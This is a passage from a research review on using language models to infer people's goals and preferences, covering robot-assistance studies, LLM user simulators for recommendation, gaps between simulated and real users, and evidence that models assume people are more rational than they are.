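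Better reasoning can correct a language model's arithmetic, but it cannot supply physical details missing from the text, such as the shape of a handle. Zhang and Soh recommend using language models to predict which tasks people will choose, and other models to handle geometry and movement. Another remedy is to give the language model pictures.

### Models that see the scene

*Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, which accepts images, to help people steer a mobile robot by hand. The model lists the tasks that make sense in the scene and picks the one the user's steering suggests. The system queries the model several times in parallel, offers to take over only when enough answers agree, and waits for the user to confirm. Thirteen people used it for jobs such as fetching a jar of pasta and pouring it into a container.

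| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering without help | 76.4% | 256 s |
| Help based on the nearest object | 40.3% | 248 s |
| Help based on Bayesian inference from distances | 45.0% | 253 s |
| Casper | 88.9% | 219 s |

The study by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence with real people that a language model can infer goals usefully for a robot, but it is weaker evidence about the likelihood. In one case, the older methods inferred that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it, while GPT-4o chose the pan. People usually put pasta in pans, and this belongs in the prior because it is known before anyone moves the gripper. The Bayesian methods had no such prior, and the study did not test a Bayesian method with one.

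To help with geometry, Casper's software also numbers the objects in the image, highlights the gripper and draws an arrow showing where the gripper has moved. Removing these marks lowered accuracy by 5.7% on average. The prompt also includes the arm's reach and instructions for telling whether an object is too far away. Some users found the system slow, and it sometimes identified the task correctly but failed to carry it out. All 13 participants were able-bodied, although people with motor impairments are among those who would benefit most.

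Scenes with many moving people are harder. For *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked people and models about 60 short recordings from robots moving among pedestrians on a university campus. The questions covered where each person was, how they moved, and how they and the robot affected each other. An answer's score is the chance that it matches the answer of a randomly chosen participant.

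| | Positions | Movement | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average person | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini, the best model overall | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The model did about as well as a typical participant but worse than simple rules applied to the pedestrians' tracked positions, even though its images included a map of those positions. Better answers about space also led to better answers about social interaction, so some apparent failures to understand people may come from misjudging where they are. The models tested are now old, but *SpatiaLab* (2026) evaluated more than 25 models that accept images and still found that they consistently did worse than people, with failures in judging depth, hidden objects and three-dimensional shape.

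Physical contact poses a related problem. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), language models described how a robot might touch a person to express an emotion. Participants rated only 47.5% of these touches appropriate and found many of them too intimate or unnatural. They rated 65.1% of the touches from a person to a robot appropriate.

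Some newer systems therefore don't use the language model for geometry. In the construction task of *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, ordinary code checks that each piece the robot plans to place is available, fits in the space and has something beneath it. All five students who built structures with the robot finished, taking 5.2 steps on average when the language model inferred their goal and 6.4 when it didn't. With so few participants and no significance test, the difference is only suggestive.

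The same study shows more clearly the risk of using behaviour models trained without people. Two programs that had learned the task by playing with each other completed it every time in simulation, in five steps. When one of them controlled the robot, four of the five students gave up in frustration.

### Predictions that are still too narrow

Current models still show the lack of variety that Zhang and Soh measured. For *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people what a companion robot should do in 210 domestic situations, for instance when its user is upset but busy working. Seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the same questions under 16 different personality descriptions. When the number of answers was matched, people gave an average of 4.68 different choices per situation, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. The entropy of the models'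 answers was between 36% and 77% of the human figure. Zhang and Soh used a different measure in 2023, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

GPT-5.6 Sol's most common answer matched a person's first choice 41% of the time. This is respectable, since even the most common human choice in each situation, which is known only in hindsight, matched just 49%. People had explicitly marked the model's suggestion as appropriate in 81.5% of cases and inappropriate in 11.7%. A companion robot can therefore behave acceptably most of the time without knowing what its user would like best.

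People's choices vary partly because individuals are inconsistent. Xu and colleagues showed each participant one situation twice, and 56 of 99 changed their first choice. Some of these changes may reflect inattention, but even a robot with a good model of its user should not predict their choice with certainty.

The remaining variation is between people, and robot researchers often handle it without a language model. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, treated the problem like film recommendation, learning what each person finds appropriate from an extended version of MANNERS-DB with about 21 ratings from each of 444 people. This improved every type of predictor they tried. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) predicts trust from how the person and the robot behave, and finds that the most informative signs differ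 between people. A text description would usually omit these signs. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) keeps a model that reads images but adds a record of what each user has done over several days, because the same gesture can call for different help with different users.

### When predicting people makes a robot worse

A robot can do worse with poor predictions of its partner's actions than with none. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) paired language-model planners with simulated partners. With the least context, a DeepSeek model controlling the robot correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action 28% of the time, and making predictions lowered its success rate by 7.1 percentage points. With the most context, it was right 49% of the time, and predicting still lowered its success rate by 2.4 points. A fair test of a behaviour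 model in planning should therefore include a robot that makes no predictions, as the construction study did.

Asking the person is often a better way to deal with uncertainty. In simulations for *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot made 11 to 13 mistakes per task when it relied only on a language model, and about 12 when it relied only on the person's actions. It made 3 or 4 when it combined both sources and asked roughly two questions per task.

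Tests of household robots with real people remain rare because they are expensive and raise safety concerns. *COOPERA* (2025) used simulated users to develop a robot assistant, then replaced them with six people. The robot's success rate on the final day was between 35% and 49%, depending on the setting.

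## Simulating users for recommendation and preference elicitation

Simulated users are even more common in recommendation research than in robotics, because a test with real customers can take weeks and may show them bad suggestions. A user simulator is a language model that researchers prompt or train to answer, click or rate as a particular user would. The model is given the user's profile, a record of their past choices and a list of items.

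*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a simulator as a probability for each item on a list, given the user's profile and history. If the profile and history describe what the person likes, this is the likelihood P(response | preferences, items). A simulator draws responses from it for a user whose preferences are already given. Applying Bayes' rule to the same probabilities lets us infer preferences from a response.

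Suppose a simulator picks the thriller from a list with probability 0.6 when the profile describes a thriller fan and 0.2 when it describes a comedy fan. If we simulate 1,000 thriller fans, we get about 600 clicks on the thriller. We can also use the same probabilities to infer a real person's tastes. One click on the thriller triples the odds that they are a thriller fan rather than a comedy fan.

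Inferring users' preferences from their choices demands more of a simulator than predicting those choices. Suppose half the users like thrillers, the other half like another genre, and users overall click the thriller 40% of the time. A simulator that gives every user a 40% chance of clicking the thriller predicts the right number of clicks, but its likelihood ratio between the two tastes is 1, so a click would reveal nothing about a user's taste.

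Researchers use simulated users to test recommenders, to train them, and to stand in for people when developing methods of asking about preferences, such as GOOD and BED-LLM. In *USB-Rec* (2025), simulated users score a recommender's replies, and the scores become its training data. *SimRec* (2026) trains a recommender on simulated conversations in which the user explains what is wrong with a suggestion. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on language-model agents in recommendation and found that the share about user simulators rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025.

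### Agent4Rec

*On Generative Agents in Recommendation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Agent4Rec, an early and influential simulator built from 1,000 copies of GPT-3.5. Each copy represents one real user of a film-rating site. Its profile contains a summary of the user's taste, which ChatGPT wrote from 25 of their ratings, and three traits: how many films the user rates (activity), how closely their ratings follow the average (conformity) and how many genres they watch (diversity). The simulated user sees four films per page, chooses which to watch, rates them, and decides whether to turn the page or leave. Its memory records what it watched and its simulated satisfaction and fatigue.

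Zhang and colleagues tested whether these simulated users shared the tastes of the real users they were based on by giving each one 20 films and asking which it would watch. When the real user had watched half of the films, 69% of the answers were right. When the real user had watched only a tenth, 62% were right, although rejecting every film would have scored 90%. In that second test, the real users had watched only about a fifth of the films that the simulated users chose.

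Zhang and colleagues blame the simulated users' mistakes on hallucination and suggest that the model tends to pick a fixed number of films. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the error rates are constant. The simulated users accepted about 75% of the films the real person had watched and roughly 36–41% of the others, whatever the mix of the two. At these rates, most acceptances will be mistakes whenever suitable films are rare. An acceptance is evidence that the person would watch the film, but the likelihood ratio is only about 2 to 1. Some of the apparent mistakes may be films that the person would have enjoyed but never came across.

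The simulated users gave higher satisfaction scores to standard recommendation algorithms than to random suggestions, as one would expect. However, they rarely gave a film one or two stars, and the study did not compare their satisfaction scores with those of real people using the same recommenders.

### Training a simulator on real choices

Wei and colleagues trained user simulators on people's recorded choices from eight datasets, including films, books, games and news. The records didn't include users' reasons, so they had a strong model with 32 billion parameters and a weak one with 3 billion each write ten accounts of how the user might have decided. They then measured how uncertain the weak model remained about the choice after reading each account. They kept cases where the strong model's accounts helped much more than the weak model's, and discarded cases where no account led to the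 item the user had picked. They fine-tuned small models on 10,000 of the cases they kept, first to imitate the accounts that led to the right choice and then to prefer them to accounts that led to a wrong one.

The test was to pick the item that a real user had chosen from a list of five, so guessing would score 20%.

| Simulator | News, using the lists people saw | Seven other datasets, using constructed lists |
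|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters, before training | 19.9% | 22.7% |
| The same model after training | 34.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.2% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 34.8% | 47.7% |

Training on real choices clearly works, since a very small model matched or beat much larger ones. But the 55% probably overstates how well it captures people's tastes. Only the news dataset recorded what users were shown. For the others, Wei and colleagues placed the chosen item among random items and items picked by two recommendation methods. A model can learn to recognize which items were added without learning the user's taste. News choices may also be harder to predict, and one dataset of real lists isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

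Filtering out choices that no account could explain removes accidental clicks, but it also removes deliberate choices that the models failed to interpret. As a result, the users in the filtered data behave more intelligibly than the real ones. Because every test case contains a choice, the simulator also never learns when a user would ignore the whole list, a limitation that Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

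When Wei and colleagues added the simulated choices to the training data of four well-known recommenders for films and games, the share of real held-out choices that appeared in the top five suggestions rose by 9–24% in relative terms. Choices from the untrained simulator also helped in most cases, but they made one recommender for games worse.

### Trait interference

Simulators like Agent4Rec are built on the assumption that a user's traits act separately, so that activity determines how long someone browses and the description of their taste determines what they pick. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, tested this assumption on Agent4Rec and a later simulator, SimUSER, both running on GPT-4o-mini, with data on films and music CDs. They switched simulated users from low to high activity and kept the rest of the profile and the suggested items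 the same. Each user could browse 20 items on five pages, with the best matches first.

The more active simulated users turned more pages, as intended, but they also became less choosy. When shown the same page of items, they picked ones whose descriptions were less similar to their own profiles. Real active users seem to behave differently. In the original data, people who rated more films gave lower ratings on average (rank correlation −0.37), although the correlation for CDs was only −0.07. These correlations compare different people, so they don't prove that browsing more makes anyone stricter, but they don't support the simulated users' growing leniency either.

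Satisfaction, which users reported on a scale from 1 to 10, also rose with activity. These are the results for Agent4Rec with films:

| Share of good matches in the list | Low activity | High activity |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.0 page, satisfaction 3.18 | 3.1 pages, satisfaction 7.44 |
| One tenth | 1.0 page, satisfaction 3.06 | 3.9 pages, satisfaction 6.51 |

Changing the activity trait moved satisfaction by 3.5 to 4.3 points, while making the list much worse moved it by less than one point. Active users browsed further through the bad list than the good one, and reported twice as much satisfaction with the bad list as inactive users did with the good one. Changing conformity or diversity had a far smaller effect than changing activity. SimUSER showed the same pattern: changing the activity trait raised satisfaction with the bad list of films from 3.89 to 6.03.

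This interference biases any preferences inferred from the simulated clicks. Suppose a thriller fan clicks on 10% of the romances they see and a romance fan clicks on 60%. If someone sees ten romances and clicks on one, the odds are about 250 to 1 that they are a thriller fan. If the words "very active" in a thriller fan's profile raise their clicks to three out of ten, a system that still uses the original rates will put the odds at only 1.4 to 1, even though the person's taste hasn't changed.

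The same interference distorts the inference when the simulator supplies the likelihood for a real person's click. If the prompt calls a thriller fan "very active" to describe stamina rather than taste, but the simulated fan clicks on 30% of romances as a result, then one real click on a romance favours the person being a romance fan by 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1.

Average satisfaction hides the problem because it depends on both the quality of the recommendations and the mix of simulated users. With the table's figures, the good list averages 5.3 and the bad list 4.8 when half the users are active. The good list scores higher, so the simulator appears to work. But if only a fifth of the users who see the good list are active, its average falls to 4.0, below the bad list's 4.8. Researchers would notice the fault only if they reported satisfaction separately for each level of activity and checked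 which items users picked.

To correct this, Kim and colleagues calculate how well each page matches the user's past choices and label it in the prompt as above, near or below the user's normal standard. The model must judge the page before it considers activity, and a simulated user who sees two poor pages in a row has to leave. They added this hand-written rule about when people give up because the language model's own behaviour was wrong. The changes reduced both the excess browsing and the inflated satisfaction.

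Evidence is mixed on whether the repaired choices are closer to real preferences. Kim and colleagues trained a recommender on the repaired choices and scored its top five suggestions against real choices. The score barely changed for Agent4Rec's active film users (0.2945 to 0.2950), whose excessive browsing the method was meant to correct. It rose more for inactive users (0.2819 to 0.3046) and for SimUSER's active users (0.2842 to 0.3024).

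### Simulated and real users on the same task

Several studies compare simulators directly with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same AI agent. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between a matchmaking company's AI sales agent and its customers, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator everything said so far and compared its next message with the customer's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 530 people to talk to four chatbots and rank them, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each person.

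| Measure | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: problems the agent solved | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues: polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Chen: messages from eventual non-buyers that showed resistance | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Chen: messages from eventual non-buyers that weighed up the offer | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Kirk and colleagues: times the first chatbot listed came top | 24.1% | 44.9% |

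The customer-service agent performed better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. These simulators supplied all the details at once and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. Simulators also rated the conversations more highly than people did, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings higher by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

Chen found that the simulator was too cooperative mainly when it played customers who didn't go on to pay. It behaved almost exactly like those who did. Real non-buyers wrote that they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, its average error fell by four-fifths, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly narrowed, because the simulator now made the buyers too reluctant.

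This makes a refusal weaker evidence about the user's goal. If buyers resist in 5% of their messages, a resistant message favours "won't buy" by 5 to 1 at the real rate for non-buyers, but by only 2.7 to 1 at the simulated rate. An assistant using the simulated rate would keep selling for too long.

The same leniency appears in product recommendation. According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), simulators tend to accept most film suggestions whatever preferences they are given, while real users reject nearly half. In *CustomerSim* (2026), simulated shoppers often accepted products with features their profiles listed as dealbreakers.

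Overall averages can hide these errors, as they did with trait interference. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping-service tasks with simulated-user success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. American participants succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about five points lower. But the gap at each difficulty level averaged 15 points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulator always failed, and 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, since the researchers sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each. Changing the model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate on the full set of tasks by up to nine points.

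Kirk and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between predicting averages and predicting individuals. In aggregate, GPT-4o's rankings of the four chatbots correlated with people's at 0.98 or above. Yet it identified a given person's favourite only 40% of the time after reading that person's conversations, and 32% of the time after holding its own conversations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and people's own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. GPT-4o also tended strongly to favour whichever chatbot came first. This bias largely cancelled out in the aggregate because the researchers had shuffled the order, but it would not cancel out in an inference about one person.

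Training user simulators on human conversations makes them more realistic, but their conversations can still be told apart from human ones. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with either a good recommender or a deliberately unhelpful one. Simulators trained only on conversations with the good recommender still showed more frustration and accepted fewer recommendations with the bad one. Their reactions were closer to people's than those of a simulator that was only prompted. However, a trained classifier could distinguish human conversations from simulated ones 99% of the time, and using only counts of words and word pairs was accurate 92% of the time.

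### The circularity problem

Testing a preference-inference system on simulated users is also misleading when the same language model simulates the user and supplies the likelihood. The simulated answers then come from the distribution that the inference assumes, so the inference will look well calibrated even if the model describes people badly.

In the question about whether Ana needs milk, overstated answer rates made the assistant 99% sure of tea when it should have been 90% sure. If the model that overstates these rates also simulates Ana, she answers at the overstated rates, so the assistant is right 99% of the time and passes the test, and running more simulated conversations would not reveal the error.

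Formulas can cause the same problem. In the flight-recommendation task, the simulated travellers never made mistakes, just as the Bayesian assistant assumed.

Circularity weakens some results on asking questions more than others. It affects the system of Piriyakulkij and colleagues most, because GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the likelihood. GOOD and some of the BED-LLM tests used different models for the two roles, which reduces the problem. The evidence for REVOIR and GUIDE also rests on simulated users. Studies in which people answered, such as those of GATE and OPEN, don't have this weakness. Grading can also introduce circularity. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how human their GPT-4o-mini simulators seemed, so the improvement they report on that measure is weak evidence about people.

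Such tests can still expose mistakes in the arithmetic or the choice of questions, and a method that fails even when its assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed when they don't. Comparisons between two methods are more reliable than absolute success rates, provided that the simulator's errors favour neither method. That condition fails when only one of the methods relies on the simulator's own likelihood.

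Using a different model to play the user is the easiest fix, but only a partial one, because models share errors. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six models from four families answer 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. The six models had 58% of the variance in their errors in common, so agreement between them did not guarantee accuracy. The shared portion may be different for clicks or conversations.

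Another fix is to generate the simulated user's choices without the language model. *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) generates these choices from an explicit, noisy function of the user's preferences and uses a language model only to refine the wording. An inference method then can't succeed just because it relies on the same assumptions as the language model about how people choose. However, the test depends on a hand-written choice rule, so a system that assumes a similar rule will still have an unfair advantage.

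Only human data that played no part in building a simulator can check it directly, and such data can also correct it. Zerhoudi used data from seven countries to estimate the models' shared error on each question, then subtracted that error from their predictions for five other countries. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Corrections taken from unrelated questions made the predictions worse.

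Zhou and colleagues recommend using separate sets of human conversations to improve a simulator and to evaluate it. They add that people don't need to repeat every simulated test, because researchers can check whether the ranking of the systems still holds with a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases. To check inferred preferences, researchers also need an independent record of what each person wants, such as the ratings the real participants in the flight study gave before they chose.

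## How rational language models take people to be

Language models expect people to pursue their goals more reliably than people actually do, and simulated customers who never lose patience may be one example. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking models to predict what people would choose and to infer what people like from what they had chosen.

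### Predicting choices between gambles

The first test used choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 choices between two gambles, such as $5 for sure or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people answered each problem, so the data show what share picked each gamble. Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in which people saw the exact probabilities and received feedback. Their benchmark for a rational choice is always the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability.

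They then asked five language models which gamble a person would choose. The table lists correlations for immediate answers first, then for chain-of-thought answers.

| Predictions from | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.38, 0.46 | 0.18, 0.57 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.34, 0.80 |
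| Claude 3 Opus | –, 0.58 | –, 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.41, 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48, 0.61 | 0.28, 0.94 |
| People's own choices | – | 0.48 |

With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's predictions followed expected value almost perfectly, while people followed it only loosely. Reasoning raised every model's correlation with people, but it also increased the average squared error for three of the four models tested both ways. People are often divided over a gamble, whereas the models that reasoned gave the same answer every time in a check of 1,000 problems. (A separate check of GPT-4o in the same paper puts its correlation with expected value at about 0.54. Two of those figures are identical to the ones for people's choices, so they are probably misplaced.)

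The form of the question partly explains this. When a model is asked to predict what one person will do, it scores best by always naming the more popular gamble, the guessing strategy that Wagner and Abend describe. But when Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what percentage of people would choose each gamble, the correlation between its answers and expected value fell only to 0.85. The correlation was 0.93 when they told it to choose as if it were a participant.

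A more serious complication is that the prompts described people as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". This suits goal inference, where the likelihood always depends on a stated goal, but it makes the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 harder to interpret. Someone who takes a certain $5 over an even chance of $11 may value certainty and have made no mistake. Part of the gap may come from preferences that the stated goal leaves out.

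When GPT-4-Turbo answered without reasoning first, its predictions were less rational but no more humanlike. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to these answers, including prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and distort probabilities. The best fit was a mixture of two rules, with an error of 0.098, compared with 0.114 for prospect theory and 0.161 for expected value. Under this mixture, its answers weighted probabilities correctly most of the time and ignored them in a minority of cases. When researchers fit the same mixture to people's choices, the second rule is usually an S-shaped distortion of probabilities, so GPT-4-Turbo's errors differed from people's.

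### Inferring preferences from choices

The second test came from a 2017 experiment by the psychologists Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp. Participants saw 47 choices that someone had made between bags of coloured sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular colour. For example, taking a single black sweet when the other bag held a red, a brown, a yellow and a blue one is strong evidence that the person likes black, but taking a bag that includes a black sweet when there is no other bag is no evidence.

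People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian model that assumed the Boltzmann formula. People therefore interpret others as approximately rational, as Baker and colleagues had found with the moving dot.

GPT-4-Turbo could not rank all 47 choices at once, so Liu and colleagues had each language model compare all 1,081 pairs, then ranked the choices by number of wins. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking when it used chain-of-thought and 0.65 when it did not.

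In a harder version, the items were electric shocks, so a person might choose an option just because it contained fewer of them. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o's judgments correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the Bayesian model's (0.68 or 0.74, depending on how that model measured preference). Liu and colleagues suggest that language models may share some of people's shortcuts for interpreting choices.

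Together, the tests suggest that language models match how people interpret others better than they match how people act. A likely reason is that models learn from books and articles whose editors have removed many mistakes. The mismatch explains how a model can seem convincingly human while predicting people badly, since the person judging it also assumes that people are rational.

This argument has two gaps. First, Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict other people's gambles, so they could not directly compare human and machine predictions, though they cite a 2006 study in which people did expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than they were themselves. Second, a ranking shows which choices count as stronger evidence but not how much stronger, so the ranking test can't determine the value of β implicit in a language model's inferences.

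### What it costs to assume too high a β

In the earlier choice between two cupboards, each goal makes one cupboard better by one unit. Suppose Ana's true β is 1, but the system assumes it is 3.

| | β = 1 (true) | β = 3 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she picks the better cupboard | 73% | 95% |
| Weight of one slip against her true goal | 2.7 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Lead that one cupboard needs for 95% confidence | 3 choices | 1 choice |

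If the goals are equally likely at first, the system assigns 95% probability to one goal after a single choice, but that goal is right only 73% of the time. If it acts at 95% confidence, it will act on the wrong goal in more than a quarter of cases. With the correct β, it would wait until Ana had picked one cupboard three more times than the other, which would take about six choices on average.

In this example, the system favours the goal that matches the cupboard Ana picks more often, whatever the value of β, so a wrong β affects only its confidence. When there is other evidence, a wrong β can also change which goal it favours. Suppose Ana has said something that favours tea by 10 to 1, and then absent-mindedly opens the coffee cupboard. With β = 1, tea is still ahead by 3.7 to 1. With β = 3, the slip outweighs her words, and coffee leads by 2 to 1.

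Assuming too low a β usually does less harm than assuming too high a β. At β = 1/3, the system would need a lead of nine choices to assign 95% probability to a goal, so it would waste time and ask unnecessary questions, but it would rarely assign high probability to the wrong goal.

Tempering the likelihood with an exponent of 1/3 would correct the error in the table, since the cube root of 20 is about 2.7. This works because Ana's slips are random. In prospect theory, people typically treat a 1% chance as if it were about 5.5%. Leaving aside how people value different sums of money, a ticket with a 1% chance of $100 then seems worth about $5.50, though its expected value is $1, and many people might prefer it to a certain $2. A Boltzmann model that values options by their expected payoff can't give the ticket a probability above one half at any β. Lowering β would raise the probability the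 model gives such choices, but wouldn't explain them.

### How newer models choose for themselves

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024. Much of the newer research is about how language models make their own choices, rather than how they expect people to choose. But when a system has a model play the person, as GOOD does, the model's own way of choosing can become the likelihood.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States, and the models fell into two groups. The choices of reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of a chooser who always maximises the expected payoff. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training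 in mathematical reasoning causes most of the difference.

The conversational models weren't good stand-ins for people either. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated best with the human participants, at 0.42. Changing the order of the two gambles, or describing gains as losses, affected conversational models much more than it affected people. People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's, but the study used just three basic pairs of gambles, which probably led people to depart from expected value especially strongly.

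Language models seem to calculate more when a gamble's probabilities are stated. When Ge and colleagues replaced the probabilities with a list of past payoffs, every leading model chose more like people and less like a payoff maximiser. The change was small for most reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Everyday choices rarely come with stated odds, so gambles that do may exaggerate how rational a model's choices would be in a kitchen or a shop.

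Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that switching on reasoning made models' choices more consistent and closer to maximising expected value. Most of their detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. With reasoning on, it switched abruptly from the safe option to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher, and it showed little sign of the loss aversion typical of people. It wasn't rational in every respect, though, because it strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones even when the known odds had no other advantage.

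The type of question also matters. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separated questions about preferences from questions about beliefs. One classic pair of preference questions comes from an experiment in which most people who were first given $1,000 chose a certain gain of $500 over an even chance of gaining $1,000. Most people who were first given $2,000 chose an even chance of losing $1,000 over a certain loss of $500. Both problems offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so switching from the certain option to the gamble is inconsistent. A typical belief question involves making a forecast from a series of past values.

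| Model | Human-like answers to 6 preference questions | | Model | Correct answers to 10 belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1 | | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 |

Larger and newer models thus had more humanlike preferences and more rational beliefs. Although the paper is from 2026, its models are about as old as those of Liu and colleagues and were not trained to reason at length. The results of Ge and colleagues suggest that such training has since moved models' choices between gambles back towards maximizing expected value. The finding about beliefs probably still holds, and it matters for inverse planning, where a system has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do.

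Reasoning does not remove the influence of context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt presented the purchase as an indulgence, such as a treat, as when it presented the purchase as practical. People's choices shift in the same direction.

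The resemblance didn't extend to the reasons for the shift. According to the theory of human choice that Sun and colleagues used, an indulgent setting should make a buyer care less about price and more about quality, but only 26% of model and framing combinations showed both changes. A model used for goal inference could therefore correctly predict that Ana buys the expensive jam on her birthday but mispredict what she would do if its price rose. Sun and colleagues compared the models with theory and published findings, not with people given the same problems, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain.

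*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that language models playing games against other players use some of the same rules of thumb as people but apply them more rigidly. A model can therefore be less than perfectly rational and still be too predictable.

### How newer models predict people

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests prediction more directly. It evaluated 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on records of people playing economic games and answering personality surveys. Even when the models had seen someone's earlier rounds in a game, the best model's predictions of the person's next move were off by an average of 17.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the models had seen the person play only other games, the best average error was 24.8.

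The predictions also varied too little. Across nine tasks, these were the standard deviations of the models' predictions as a share of the human figure:

| Model | Spread of predictions compared with people |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% |
| Centaur, trained on human choices | 93% |

Too high a β would narrow predictions in this way, but so would ignoring differences between people, and some of the nine tasks were about personality or age. The figures show that current models still underestimate how much people vary, but they don't show how much of this is because the models overrate people's rationality.

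One of the games in *BehaviorBench* tests the assumption more directly. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average should be about 50 and the best choice about 33. If everyone works that out and picks 33, the best choice falls to 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to 0. A player who expects everyone to reason perfectly picks 0, and will often lose to someone with a more realistic view of the group.

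GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, won 17% of its sessions against recorded human players, and no model won more. The newer GPT-5.4 won 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. This fits the idea that reasoning makes models expect other players to be more rational than they are. But Claude Opus 5 won 16%, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation. Models may also lose because they misread the feedback from earlier rounds.

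Other results are more favourable to the models. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot. In one scenario, people chose between two teaching jobs, and some read that they already held one of them. People tended to favour whichever option they supposedly already had. Agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-5, given the participants' demographic details and conversations, reproduced this bias closely. However, the scenarios come from a famous 1988 study. The models may well have learned about the bias from descriptions of that study, and a well-known bias is easier to predict than someone's everyday mistakes.

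A likelihood model must also capture how people's choices vary around an average bias, because that variation determines how probable each act is. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used language models in place of participants in nine experiments on business operations. In one, people ordered too little stock of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. The models usually reproduced the direction of such effects and whether they were statistically significant, but often missed the spread and shape of people's answers. The study did not include reasoning models, so its results apply only to conversational ones.

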